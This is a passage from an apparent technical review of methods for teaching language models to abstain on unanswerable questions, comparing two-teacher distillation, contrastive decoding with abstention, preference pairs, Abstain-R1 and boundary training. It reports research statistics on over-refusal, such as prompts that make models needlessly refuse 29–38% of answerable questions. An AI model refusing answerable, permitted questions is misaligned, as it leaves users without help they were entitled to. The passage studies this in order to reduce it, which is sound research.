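| Llama-3.2-3B | Best distillation from the strong teacher alone | 70.6% | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Both teachers | 73.0% | 73.3 |

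A needless refusal scores 0, so after training with both teachers the false-refusal rate can't be above 17% for Qwen or 27% for Llama. Qwen improved on both answerable and unanswerable questions, which a shift in the refusal threshold alone couldn't achieve. Llama refused far more of the unanswerable questions but scored about 2 points lower on the answerable ones. Half of Llama's training questions were unanswerable, compared with about a quarter of Qwen's, which may have biased it toward refusing.

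Most of the gain came from ordinary on-policy distillation. The weak teacher raised correct refusals by a further 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama, with almost no change on answerable questions.

### Deciding while the model writes

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, leave the model's weights alone. Their method, contrastive decoding with abstention, runs the model on three prompts for every token:

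- the question alone, which draws on memory
- the question with its context
- the question and context with an instruction to abstain if the answer isn't available

The method takes a weighted average of the three sets of token scores, with weights that depend on the model's uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token distribution and compares this with the entropy on prompts that contain only placeholders. If the real question or context lowers the entropy a lot, the model seems to have relevant information.

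Let r be the fraction by which entropy falls. (The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, which would reward uncertainty, but the explanation makes the intention clear.) The weights for memory and context are

w_memory = r_memory² / (r_memory + r_context)

w_context = r_context² / (r_memory + r_context)

and the abstention prompt gets the remainder. If the context lowers entropy by 95% and the question alone lowers it by 5%, the context gets a weight of 0.90 and the abstention prompt about 0.10. If both lower it by only 5%, the abstention prompt gets 0.95. A variant with momentum blends each weight with its value at the previous token, so that one misleading phrase can't suddenly change the source.

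Low entropy indicates that a model is confident, but a confident answer can still be wrong, so the method would help little when a model assigns high probability to the false claim that copper horse armor provides 8 points.

Kim and colleagues built a test in which a quarter of the cases were unanswerable from either source. They counted an answer as known if the model got it right in at least eight of ten attempts, and as unknown only if it failed all ten. Leaving out the cases in between makes the test easier than real use. They compared their method with prompting and with SFT, in which the target was the answer or a refusal, depending on what the model and context contained. The rates below, for Llama 3 8B, follow from the published scores and are approximate:

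| Dataset | Method | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Separation | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Abstention prompt | 76% | 38% | 1.0 | 51% |
| Natural Questions | SFT | 33% | 6% | 1.1 | 72% |
| Natural Questions | Contrastive decoding | 61% | 19% | 1.1 | 71% |
| HotpotQA | Abstention prompt | 73% | 29% | 1.2 | 60% |
| HotpotQA | SFT | 47% | 6% | 1.5 | 78% |
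| HotpotQA | Contrastive decoding | 65% | 14% | 1.5 | 78% |
| TriviaQA | Abstention prompt | 76% | 30% | 1.2 | 60% |
| TriviaQA | SFT | 49% | 11% | 1.2 | 69% |
| TriviaQA | Contrastive decoding | 67% | 12% | 1.6 | 81% |

Contrastive decoding reduced the over-refusal that the abstention prompt caused on its own. Kim and colleagues report that it outperforms SFT throughout, but on two of the three datasets the two methods have about the same separation and share of right answers, and differ mainly in their threshold. On the third, TriviaQA, contrastive decoding is clearly better. Matching SFT without training is a good result, but generating a response took about 2.4 to 2.75 times as long as usual.

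### Comparison with preference pairs

| Method | What it needs | Learns from its own current responses | What sets the refusal threshold | Evidence on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Labelled contexts and two responses for each | No | Share or weight of refusal pairs | False refusals fell for some models and rose for others |
| Abstain-R1 | Labelled questions, reference answers and explanations, and a model to check the explanations | Yes | Rewards and penalties | 20.4% false refusals, but 39.0% on world knowledge |
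| Boundary training | Four checked contexts per question | No | Required distances from zero and loss weights | About 24% false refusals |
| Two-teacher distillation | Two other models and questions that only the strong one can answer | Yes | No direct setting | No false-refusal rate, only answer scores |
| Contrastive decoding | No training data, but more computing for every response | No training | No direct setting | About 12–19% false refusals for Llama 3 8B |

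(The last column comes from different tests, so its percentages don't rank the methods.)

Preference pairs can also use a model's own responses. Divide-Then-Align does this, but it samples them only once, before training, while reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation sample throughout training. Sampling new responses between rounds of DPO would narrow this difference.

Changing the training algorithm doesn't fix poorly constructed contexts. *GRACE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to answer or abstain based on retrieved passages. It uses equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient contexts and a fixed number of passages, which are much the same precautions one would take when building preference pairs carefully.

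Changing the penalty in Abstain-R1 or the share of refusal pairs requires another training run. With the score from boundary training, developers could instead set a cut-off for each application without retraining. They could require a score above 1 before the model answers, or accept one above −1. Sato and colleagues don't test this. The same approach should work for a DPO model whose refusals always begin the same way.

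None of the four main experiments includes a model trained on preference pairs, so they provide no direct evidence that any of the four methods beats DPO on the same contexts. Liang and colleagues compare Abstain-R1 with prompting and SFT, Sato and colleagues compare boundary training with other supervised methods, and Hou and colleagues compare only distillation methods. Kim and colleagues compare contrastive decoding with prompting, other decoding methods, SFT and a separate verifier.

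*DECLINECRAFT* comes closest to a direct comparison of preference pairs and reinforcement learning. It tested Trust-Align 3B, trained on preference pairs, and Abstain-R1, trained with reinforcement learning, on the same questions. Both models started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They refused similar shares of the unanswerable questions, but Trust-Align attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while Abstain-R1 attempted 73.1%. This favors Abstain-R1, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is the better method, because the models also differed in training data, standards of answerability and prompts.

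Sato and colleagues' data would allow a fairer comparison of DPO, boundary training and GRPO. The second and third levels of each chain already form a mirrored pair, so a developer could train the same model on the same contexts with each method, then compare false-refusal rates at equal rates of correct refusal.
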